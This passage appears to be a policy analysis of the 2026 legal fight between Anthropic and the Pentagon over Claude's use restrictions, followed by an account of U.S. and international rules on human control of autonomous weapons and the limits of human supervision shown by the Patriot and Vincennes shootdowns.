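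A designation goes further than changing suppliers because it also applies to Claude inside other companies' products. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of investigating every contractor's use of the model. In California, when the government raised the problem of subcontractors, Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules appeared to cover it and that Michael had not mentioned it in his memorandum.

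The D.C. Circuit also disagreed with Lin about notice. It held that the need to act quickly allowed the department to hear Anthropic after the exclusion rather than before. It treated any breach of the act's notice rules as harmless because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge". The department had sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider on 3 June. But Hegseth had already posted in February, "This decision is final."

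On retaliation, the majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the department excluded the company because it refused "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not because it supported regulation of AI. The timing is consistent with that finding, since Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years without being punished for it.

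Anthropic's general statements in support of regulation probably did not provoke the designation. Its public criticism of the department during the negotiation is harder to rule out as a cause, because Michael gave it as one of his reasons.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

"Manipulate" can mean to handle or shape something, or to control it by underhand means. Henderson argued that it should have the second meaning here, and refer to intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, because the neighbouring words include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function".

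Anthropic's conduct does not fit that description, because the company wrote its restrictions into a contract and the department knew about them from the start. Henderson concluded that Congress had not meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

She also worried that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaces Anthropic would have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

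Frazier (2026) takes a similar view in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*. He criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words show that it had different threats in mind.

The wording of the two statutes supports the majority. Congress wrote "an adversary" and "otherwise subvert" in the older law but "any person" and "otherwise manipulate" in 2018, and courts usually assume that a change in wording is meant to change the meaning. Henderson's reading could also make it harder to act against a supplier that openly plans to weaken a product the military relies on.

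The majority's reading has no obvious limit. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's agreement also lets it run its own classifiers, and a classifier that blocks a request denies a function more directly than a line in Anthropic's contract. If all of this counts as manipulation, almost any AI supplier could qualify as a risk, and the secretary would be nearly free to choose which ones to exclude. Henderson's interpretation therefore seems better, though the text allows both.

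### How the two results fit together

| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "subvert" | "manipulate" |
| Does it require hostility or bad motive? | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to the majority |
| What the department may exclude the supplier from | National security systems | A wider range of information technology, including contractors' |
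| Result | Lin set the designation aside | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

The rulings' interpretations of the two statutes are compatible. A company can manipulate its product in the majority's broad sense without being an adversary that subverts a military system. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

The constitutional rulings are much harder to reconcile. They differ partly because the courts reviewed different measures. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies, which are difficult to explain as precautions against a faulty model. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion from the department's own supply chain.

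But Lin also found that the § 3252 designation was retaliation. Hegseth signed both letters, which have the same date, and relied on Michael's memorandum for both. It would be strange if he punished Anthropic for its speech with one letter but not the other. Neither court has to follow the other, so the contradiction may last until the Supreme Court takes it up or one of the rulings changes on appeal.

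### What the next developer can expect

A defense secretary who wants to exclude a developer now has good reason to use the 2018 act. Only the D.C. Circuit hears challenges under it, so no other appeals court can adopt Henderson's view. The secretary can probably use the act against a company that has been completely open about its restrictions.

The government would find the wider measures harder to defend. Its lawyers have conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic, and Lin's ruling against the order to civilian agencies still stands. A developer that refuses a military use therefore risks its defence business, including sales through contractors, but it should be able to keep its other customers.

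Some of those customers may still leave on cautious legal advice, which would bring about part of the boycott that Hegseth had no power to order. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. For a contractor with one large military customer, dropping Anthropic may be cheaper than proving that Claude was not used in a particular product.

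Lin's ruling also gives developers an incentive to object publicly. It protected Anthropic's public criticism, not its refusal to sign, so a developer that refuses quietly would have a weaker free-speech claim. In the D.C. Circuit, even a developer that speaks out may lose if the department can point to a contract term the developer refused.

### Could the government compel a developer to supply its model?

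At the meeting of 24 February, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act. He never did, so neither court had to decide whether he could have. Lin treated the threat as evidence of pretext, because using the act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling the company a danger.

The Defense Production Act dates from 1950, and Congress must periodically renew its main powers. As it stood in February, it let the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to fill them before other orders. That power covers any company the president finds capable of doing the work. Wilful disobedience is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

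How far this power would reach depends on what the government demanded. The government could most easily defend a demand for Claude Gov without the two restrictions. Claude Gov already exists, and the restrictions are contract terms, so Anthropic would not have to change the model.

Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is protected by the Commerce Department's rules for such orders, which generally let a supplier reject a buyer that will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". The government would reply that the phrase refers to things like price and delivery, and that Anthropic had already rewritten its policy for this customer. Commerce can also direct a supplier to accept an order it could otherwise reject. The government would probably have the stronger argument, but no court has decided the question for an AI model.

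A demand to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain requests would be much more doubtful. The same rules generally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and a model with different behaviour is arguably a different product. However, Trump used the act in March 2020 to press General Motors to make ventilators, which are very different from cars. But General Motors was already preparing to build them with a partner, and an inspector can check a ventilator against its specification.

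Retraining a model involves many judgments about how it should respond, and nobody can fully specify them. Anthropic would probably argue that these judgments are a form of expression and that the U.S. Constitution forbids the government to dictate them. Courts have not settled this question. The government could reply that it was buying a tool for its own use, not making Anthropic say anything to the public.

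The closest precedent for AI is weaker than either demand. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on the training and safety testing of their most powerful models, but his order did not require them to provide a different product.

Compelled retraining would also make little sense on the department's own theory. If Michael was right that a hostile developer could hide biases in a "black box", the department should be most worried about a model trained by people under threat of prosecution. It might do better to demand the model's weights and have another contractor do the training. It is also uncertain whether the act allows that, since its clearest power is over orders for goods and services.

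### The appeals and the removal of Claude

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with precedents and with Lin's decision.

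A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta, a group of former national security officials, and the Catholic theologians urged the full court to take the case, as Law360 reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. These cases show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings, but they are weak evidence of the odds unless we also know how many petitions it denied.

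The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, on 2 April. Both sides then asked for a pause until the D.C. Circuit had ruled, and the appeal was still on hold when Lin issued her final decision in August. Bot Mutiny cites a WIRED report that both rulings could face years of appeals.

The military removed Anthropic's products while the litigation was still under way. In the first week of March, the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove them within 180 days, and the removal was complete by the end of September. If Anthropic wins its remaining appeal, it will regain the right to compete for military work and contractors will again be able to build Claude into military systems, but the department still won't have to buy Claude.

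## What human control do the rules require?

The limits on autonomous weapons in OpenAI's contract, and to a lesser extent in Google's, depend on the government's own rules. The main American one is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012, whose current version dates from January 2023.

The directive sets conditions on how the military designs, tests and approves autonomous weapons, but it doesn't ban them or require a person to approve each attack. When the department released the 2023 version, Michael Horowitz, who ran the office responsible for it, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

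### Judgment, testing and limits

The directive's central condition is that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2016 statement to the United Nations, cited by Tan, the United States said the vagueness is deliberate because the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which the weapon operates. The Congressional Research Service explains that "judgment" means a broader human role in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it.

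A commander can exercise the judgment that the directive requires before the weapon is launched. An officer who sends a weapon to patrol a certain valley for two hours, knowing what it will attack there, has exercised judgment even if nobody sees the targets. OpenAI's contract bans directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or policy "requires human control". Because the directive requires judgment rather than control, the government could argue that the ban never takes effect for a weapon the department has approved as autonomous.

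The directive also requires realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts, and more testing when the software changes. It gives no acceptable failure rate. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. It requires the under secretary for research and engineering, the post Emil Michael held during the dispute with Anthropic, to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Amodei's statement gave no threshold either, so the two sides argued about whether models were reliable enough when neither had published a figure.

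A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must stop or get input from an operator. The rule sets no maximum time or area. A six-hour flight over a whole province could satisfy it if the commander intended that and the weapon stayed within those limits.

The rules on stopping a weapon are harder to interpret. Operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off, and any AI in it must meet the department's principle that people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. But the directive treats weapons whose operators can stop an attack as only one kind of autonomous weapon, so it evidently allows others. For a weapon beyond radio contact, the only way to end an attack may be a limit its engineers built in, and it is unclear whether such a limit satisfies the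 principle.

### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and has passed a legal review.

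Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles against objects such as missiles and drones, when the attack is very fast or comes in large numbers;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some kinds of jamming.

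The 2023 revision added the exemption for uncrewed vehicles. The gun at the air base would be exempt while it shot at incoming drones under supervision. The three officials would have to approve the gun if the base wanted it to pick out and shoot attackers on foot, or to shoot at drones with nobody able to stop it. An exemption covers only this review, so the rules on testing, legality and human judgment still apply.

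In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver clause does not cover the testing rules or the requirement for human judgment. Congress has since made waivers more visible. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver, and the act for fiscal 2025 requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. (Congress passes such an act every year to set defence policy.)

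A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. These reviews could become a serious burden for a weapon built around a commercial language model, because Hegseth wants new models within 30 days of release and the directive doesn't specify how different a model must be before the old approval lapses. A model that only ranks targets for a staff officer probably doesn't need a review under the directive, which covers only weapon systems.

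Outsiders know very little about how the review has worked in practice. As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through it, according to a Congressional Research Service report quoted by Human Rights Watch (2023). When DefenseScoop (2023) asked four years later, a spokesperson would not discuss any particular weapon. The review may have deterred the services from proposing autonomous weapons, the services may have classed their weapons as semi-autonomous, or the approvals may be secret.

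### The update ordered in 2026

Trump's memorandum of 5 June gave the department until 3 September to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* says the aim is "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risk of a hasty revision. He asked what the department would do to limit the danger if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

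No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have revised the directive without releasing it. The law requires the secretary to tell the defence committees of any change within 30 days, so members of Congress could know about a revision that the public has not seen. The 2023 version remains the latest public statement of the policy.

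### Nuclear weapons and the bills in Congress

American policy on nuclear weapons is stricter. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out such a decision. Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

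These are all policy statements. A draft from the Senate Armed Services Committee would go further by prohibiting the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would still let AI help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban. Models like those in Payne's crisis games could probably also still advise a president on whether to launch.

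The nuclear ban is part of the committee's version of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027, which it finished on 10 June. Several Democrats, including Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly, had introduced bills on military AI after the Anthropic dispute. The committee's Republican majority accepted a text based mainly on a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which also included large parts of Kelly's bill. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly wanted humans to keep authority over lethal force as AI becomes more common in war.

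The text repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but gives it more content. Autonomous weapons would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include a way to intervene or end an attack;
- have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control;
- send their controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of how they selected their targets.

Read strictly, this would rule out a weapon that flies beyond radio contact and chooses its own targets, which the directive permits after review. It would still not require anyone to approve an attack in advance. The committee also urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it does not oppose autonomous weapons in general.

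The draft would make the senior review a legal requirement and create a database of failures and near misses. It relies on the Pentagon's office of operational testing to check that weapons work against an adaptive enemy, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The House Armed Services Committee approved a shorter version that requires the Pentagon to update its directive but leaves more of the detail to the department. The Arms Control Association described the Senate text's prospects in Congress as uncertain, and no final act for fiscal 2027 appears to have passed by early December. If the Senate's requirements became law, OpenAI's clause would have a firmer rule to refer to, which the department could no longer change by itself.

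### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners mostly use a different standard, "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British organisation, introduced the phrase in 2013 while criticising its government's policy on autonomous weapons. Every weapon involves some human action, so the word "meaningful" was meant to exclude token involvement, such as only pressing a start button.

People who use the phrase "meaningful human control" disagree about how much control it requires. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want a ban on autonomous weapons, has set one of the strictest tests. Under this test, a commander must be fully aware of the situation at the time of each specific attack, have enough time to think, and be able to call the attack off quickly.

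Horowitz proposed a looser definition in 2015 with Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the original directive. It requires people to make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful. The weapon must also be properly designed and tested, and its operators trained. An officer who switches on the air base's gun for a night could meet this definition but would fail the stricter test, because they know nothing about the individual drones that will arrive. A state could therefore support "meaningful human control" at the United Nations and mean something close to the American policy.

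The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to give the phrase a firmer basis in 2018. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this into two conditions for a system that includes both people and machines:

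1. **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
2. **Tracing.** At least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do and the effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold that person responsible for them.

Suppose the officer at the air base wants to stop the attacking drones without hitting a medical helicopter. If the gun fires at anything that approaches quickly, its behaviour does not track the officer's reason for sparing the helicopter. Engineers could fix this by designing the gun to recognise helicopters, or the officer could keep helicopters out of the area. Tracing fails if the officer does not know how the gun selects targets, the engineers never learned where the base would use it, and nobody else understands both.

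On this account, control does not require a person to approve each shot. A well-understood gun that fires by itself in an empty desert might meet both conditions. Approval is also not enough for control, because both conditions might be unmet when an operator has two seconds to approve a recommendation from a model that nobody understands.

The account is less useful as a legal rule for inspectors deciding which weapons to reject than as an explanation of why a particular arrangement is bad. The engineers, the general and the operator may have different reasons, and the theory does not settle whose reasons the weapon should track when they conflict. It also gives no measure of how well a system must respond for control to be meaningful. But its emphasis on understanding fits Anthropic's case closely, because a developer that can't predict how its model will fail can't give a commander the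 knowledge that tracing requires.

### What the law of war demands, and what the Red Cross would add

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general law of war covers them. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians. They must not attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, such as cancelling an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. States that have joined Additional Protocol I of 1977 must check whether each new weapon is lawful. The United States has not joined, but its Department of Defense requires its own legal reviews.

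Autonomy causes the most difficulty for the duty to cancel an attack. A pilot who sees a school bus stop beside the target after launch has to break off, but if nobody is watching, the bus may never become apparent. It is disputed whether this makes it unlawful to launch a weapon that nobody can watch, or only requires more care beforehand. Governments that consider existing law sufficient can point out that commanders already fire missiles they cannot recall, although a person has chosen the target for most such missiles.

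The ICRC thinks the gap needs new rules. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (ICRC, 2026) calls for talks on a new protocol and warns that users of these weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will hit, or when and where. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

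For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants four sorts of limits:

- on targets, so that the weapon attacks only things that are military by nature;
- on duration, area and scale, so that a person can exercise judgment about a specific attack;
- on the situation, for example by confining use to places without civilians;
- on the way people and the weapon work together, so that someone can supervise, intervene in time and switch it off.

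A rule against unpredictable weapons would give legal force to much of Anthropic's technical objection, but it would also affect narrow classifiers whose errors their makers could not explain. The ban on targeting people is different because better technology would not remove it, and in that respect it is closer to the Catholic theologians' position than to Amodei's.

### The talks at the United Nations

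The parties to the weapons convention have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Their expert group agreed in 2023 that states should, when necessary, limit the targets of such weapons and the duration, area and scale of their operation. The ICRC wants mostly the same limits, but the phrase "when necessary" lets each state decide whether they are needed.

Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the group's final text, from September, affirms that human control and judgment are required to comply with international law. The text also restricts systems that cannot comply. The United States made a limited concession by accepting the mention of control. According to Reaching Critical Will, the American delegation had opposed the term in March and suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead.

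Russia, the United States and some others obtained several cuts in return. The final text does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and it leaves out design, development and ethics. These cuts removed most of what would have applied to a company that trains a model. The text contains almost nothing about how well anyone must understand a model before the military puts it in a weapon.

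Outside the convention, most countries have repeatedly supported action. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* reports that 164 states voted for the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. The campaign counted 161 states in favour of the 2024 resolution and 156 in 2025. These resolutions are not binding, and a vote for one is not a promise to join a treaty. By September 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties.

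The convention works by consensus, so a majority was not enough to open negotiations at its review conference in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate". Early on 21 November the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives 2028 as the target date. The instrument may be a binding protocol or a set of voluntary principles, and any party can still block it.

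The main positions are as follows:

**Russia** considers existing law sufficient and did the most to prevent negotiations. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) relays a Guardian report in which diplomats accused Russia of filibustering.

**The United States** also resists a binding treaty, but the same diplomats said its delegates, unlike Russia's, had looked for wording everyone could accept. Washington proposed taking five years to settle a mandate. It said Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that week.

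**China** was among the states willing to consider a new protocol, but it has proposed a very narrow ban. In a 2022 paper, it listed five features of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon: it is lethal, it acts without human intervention throughout, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it can learn beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would not cover one that people can switch off.

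The states that want a treaty hoped to complete one within a year. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that 15 months can be enough.

The position of European governments is less clear. Bot Mutiny lists European and NATO states among those open to a new protocol, but also names Britain, France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. They may have been willing to accept a protocol while hoping for a non-binding agreement instead.

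Supporters could take the talks to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, or write a treaty among themselves, as others did for cluster munitions. Either route would be faster, but a treaty does not bind a state that refuses to join. Russia and the United States would probably refuse, so the new rules would not bind two of the countries whose weapons prompted them.

### A radar-hunting weapon under two standards

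A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s and needs no language model or other modern AI, detects signals from enemy radars and attacks them without further human action, so Tan considers it arguably autonomous under the American definition.

An air force might, for example, program such a weapon with the signals of one type of air defence radar and send it to search a square 30 kilometres on each side for up to four hours. Several of these radars may be in the square, but nobody knows where.

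Under the directive, the weapon is autonomous because a type of radar is not a "specific target group". It is also offensive and explosive, so no exemption applies and the three officials must review it. The commander can then satisfy the requirement for human judgment by choosing the radar type, the square and the four hours. The law of war still requires the commander to consider which civilians might be near a radar.

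If an operator had located a particular radar and sent the weapon to attack it, the weapon would be semi-autonomous and exempt from the review. That classification becomes doubtful if the radar moves away and the weapon searches for it. Tan raises the same problem with a formation of tanks that scatters before a swarm of drones arrives, and finds no clear answer in the directive.

The ICRC's proposal would allow some radar-hunting weapons. An air defence radar is a military object by nature, and a fixed list of signals makes the weapon's targets fairly predictable. The soldiers operating the radar may die, but the weapon does not target them. The problem is how this air force wants to use the weapon.

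| Feature of the mission | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon attacks any radar of the listed type | Allowed after senior review | Allowed, if the type is purely military |
| It searches 900 square kilometres for four hours | Allowed, if the commander intends it and the tests support it | Probably too broad for judgment about a specific attack |
| A radar may be parked among apartment blocks | Depends on the expected civilian harm and the precautions | Probably forbidden |
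| Nobody can contact the weapon after launch | Allowed, if it stays within its limits or stops itself | Probably forbidden, since nobody could intervene |

The two standards would lead to the same judgment about a twenty-minute flight over a small patch of desert, with a radio link that lets an operator call off the dive. They differ most when the area is large, civilians live there and the link is gone. Under the directive, a commander can make up for not seeing the target by planning carefully before launch. The ICRC accepts this only within much tighter limits, because the facts a commander relied on may no longer be true several hours later.

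The ICRC's limits also have a military disadvantage. A weapon is most likely to lose its link where jamming is heavy, which is also where air defences are most dangerous. An air force that followed the proposal might have to send a crewed aircraft instead, or not attack the radar at all. But the link protects civilians only if the person supervising the weapon notices a mistake in time.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

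A new American headquarters will soon have to apply these rules to large numbers of weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service will also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

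*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November calls for a first commander to be chosen by 7 January 2027 and for the command to reach an initial working state by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, and the Senate committee's draft would require a command for robotics and autonomous systems. If Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

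The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems quickly and on a large scale. The mission statement Vincent quotes does not mention human judgment, though the directive would apply regardless. Under the directive, combatant commanders must use autonomous weapons in line with how the weapons were tested and approved, and may not modify a weapon to operate outside its approval without getting a new approval.

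Hegseth also wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which would presumably let it buy and develop weapons as well as use them. The officers who test a weapon could then report to the same commander who wants to field it. The senior review would be the main outside check, but its three officials could face many cheap drones whose software changes often. They could approve broad families of weapons, ask for more waivers, or let a backlog of reviews slow the command down. The pending update to the directive may determine which of these happens.

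## Can a supervisor stop a bad attack in time?

Raytheon has described its Patriot air defence system as having "automated operations" with a human override, according to Brookings. Even so, American Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

### What the supervisor has to do

A supervisor on the loop has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide to stop the attack, and act before the weapon strikes. At the air base, an operator might have to spot that one of twelve symbols is moving like a helicopter, work out that it is the medical flight, decide that sparing it is worth the risk, and press the right button.

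The operator also needs information that does not come from the weapon. If the only evidence is a symbol that the software has labelled "hostile", the operator has nothing to check that label against. The operator must also have the authority to refuse. Someone who expects a reprimand for holding fire, but not for firing at what the screen showed, will probably let the weapon fire.

People are bad at supervising even when they have all of that. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he explains that attention fades when nothing unusual happens for hours, and that operators lose the skill of controlling a system by hand if they rarely do it. When something goes wrong, they notice late and need time to work out what is happening. After the 2003 shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's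 air defence centre asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

An agent built on a language model could be even harder for a supervisor to understand. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, points out that after an agent has worked independently for a long time, its actual state may no longer match what its supervisor believes. A correction based on that outdated belief may then make no sense.

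### Twelve engagements in one minute

Suppose the air base's system has twelve engagements lined up in a 60-second window, and the operator needs 20 seconds to check each one. The operator can check three. If errors are equally likely in all twelve, and the operator catches 70% of the errors in the engagements they check, supervision stops this share of all errors:

(3 ÷ 12) × 0.70 = 0.175, or 17.5%

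More generally, if *n* engagements fall in a window of *T* seconds, each check takes *t* seconds, and the operator catches a share *c* of the errors in the engagements they check, supervision stops a share *c* × *T*/(*n* × *t*) of all errors, up to a maximum of *c*. All the numbers here are invented, but they show which changes matter most.

| Change | Engagements checked | Share of all errors stopped |
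|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 12 | 17.5% |
| Better training raises the catch rate to 90% | 3 of 12 | 22.5% |
| The system spreads the engagements over two minutes | 6 of 12 | 35% |
| The operator watches half as many weapons | 3 of 6 | 35% |
| Half as many weapons, and two minutes | 6 of 6 | 70% |
| The operator checks in 10 seconds, but catches only 35% | 6 of 12 | 17.5% |

An overloaded operator benefits much more from extra time or fewer weapons to supervise than from better training. Hurrying may not help, because operators usually check less well when they rush.

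The example ignores that a good operator would look at the most doubtful engagements first. If the software could flag three engagements that together contained 60% of the errors, supervision would stop 42% of all errors. But this works only if the software can estimate when it is likely to be wrong, and learned models' estimates are least reliable in situations unlike their training.

In other respects the example is too optimistic, because the operator starts checking in the first second, never loses track, and still has time to press the button after the last check.

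### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot can run in a semi-automatic mode, where an operator must authorise each launch, or an automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts eleven engagements by American units during the invasion of Iraq. In nine, Patriot successfully engaged ballistic missiles. In the other two, it destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. That is a friendly-fire rate of 18%, although eleven engagements are too few to estimate the long-run rate reliably.

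The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first shootdown. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Engineers had set broad criteria for that symbol to cover many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's descent met those criteria. The crew had about one minute to act. They interrogated the aircraft's transponder, got no reply and launched.

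Almost every independent source of information failed at once. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot battery had not loaded one set of identification codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and no wider picture of the airspace. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. According to the inquiry, if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

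The two governments stressed different causes. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US Central Command blamed the transponder and found no negligence by the crew. The British inquiry treated the transponder as one of several contributing factors, along with the classification criteria, the training and the rules for firing in self-defence. Both findings can be right, because a crew can follow bad procedures without being negligent.

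After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so the system could pick a target but not fire. Radar interference then produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the battery was in automatic mode, Patriot fired as soon as a launcher was available. There was no ballistic missile at the predicted location, and the interceptor's seeker locked on to the F-18.

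An Army board thought the officer should have aborted the interceptor in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers that unfair. He doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft, and he thinks the board judged the officer with hindsight. His account seems persuasive, since the officer had not meant to fire and had only seconds to discover what had happened. In theory there was a delay, but it depended on one person remembering, under pressure, which mode another unit was in.

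Hawley had warned in an unpublished paper in 1992 that the Army was heading for this kind of accident. He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

### The USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The machine's data was mostly right, but the crew misread it and mistook the climbing airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter.

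The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the decision from the ship's data tapes. The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, while also fighting Iranian gunboats. An operator had picked up a military transponder signal, possibly from another aircraft still on the ground, and attributed it to the airliner. Crew members then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the tapes show it climbing the whole time.

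The investigators thought one crew member had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the story of an attacking fighter, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Others accepted that crew member's reports. One officer stood up and told the captain, Rogers, that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard, but the warning changed nothing. The captain of another American ship nearby had judged that the aircraft was not a threat.

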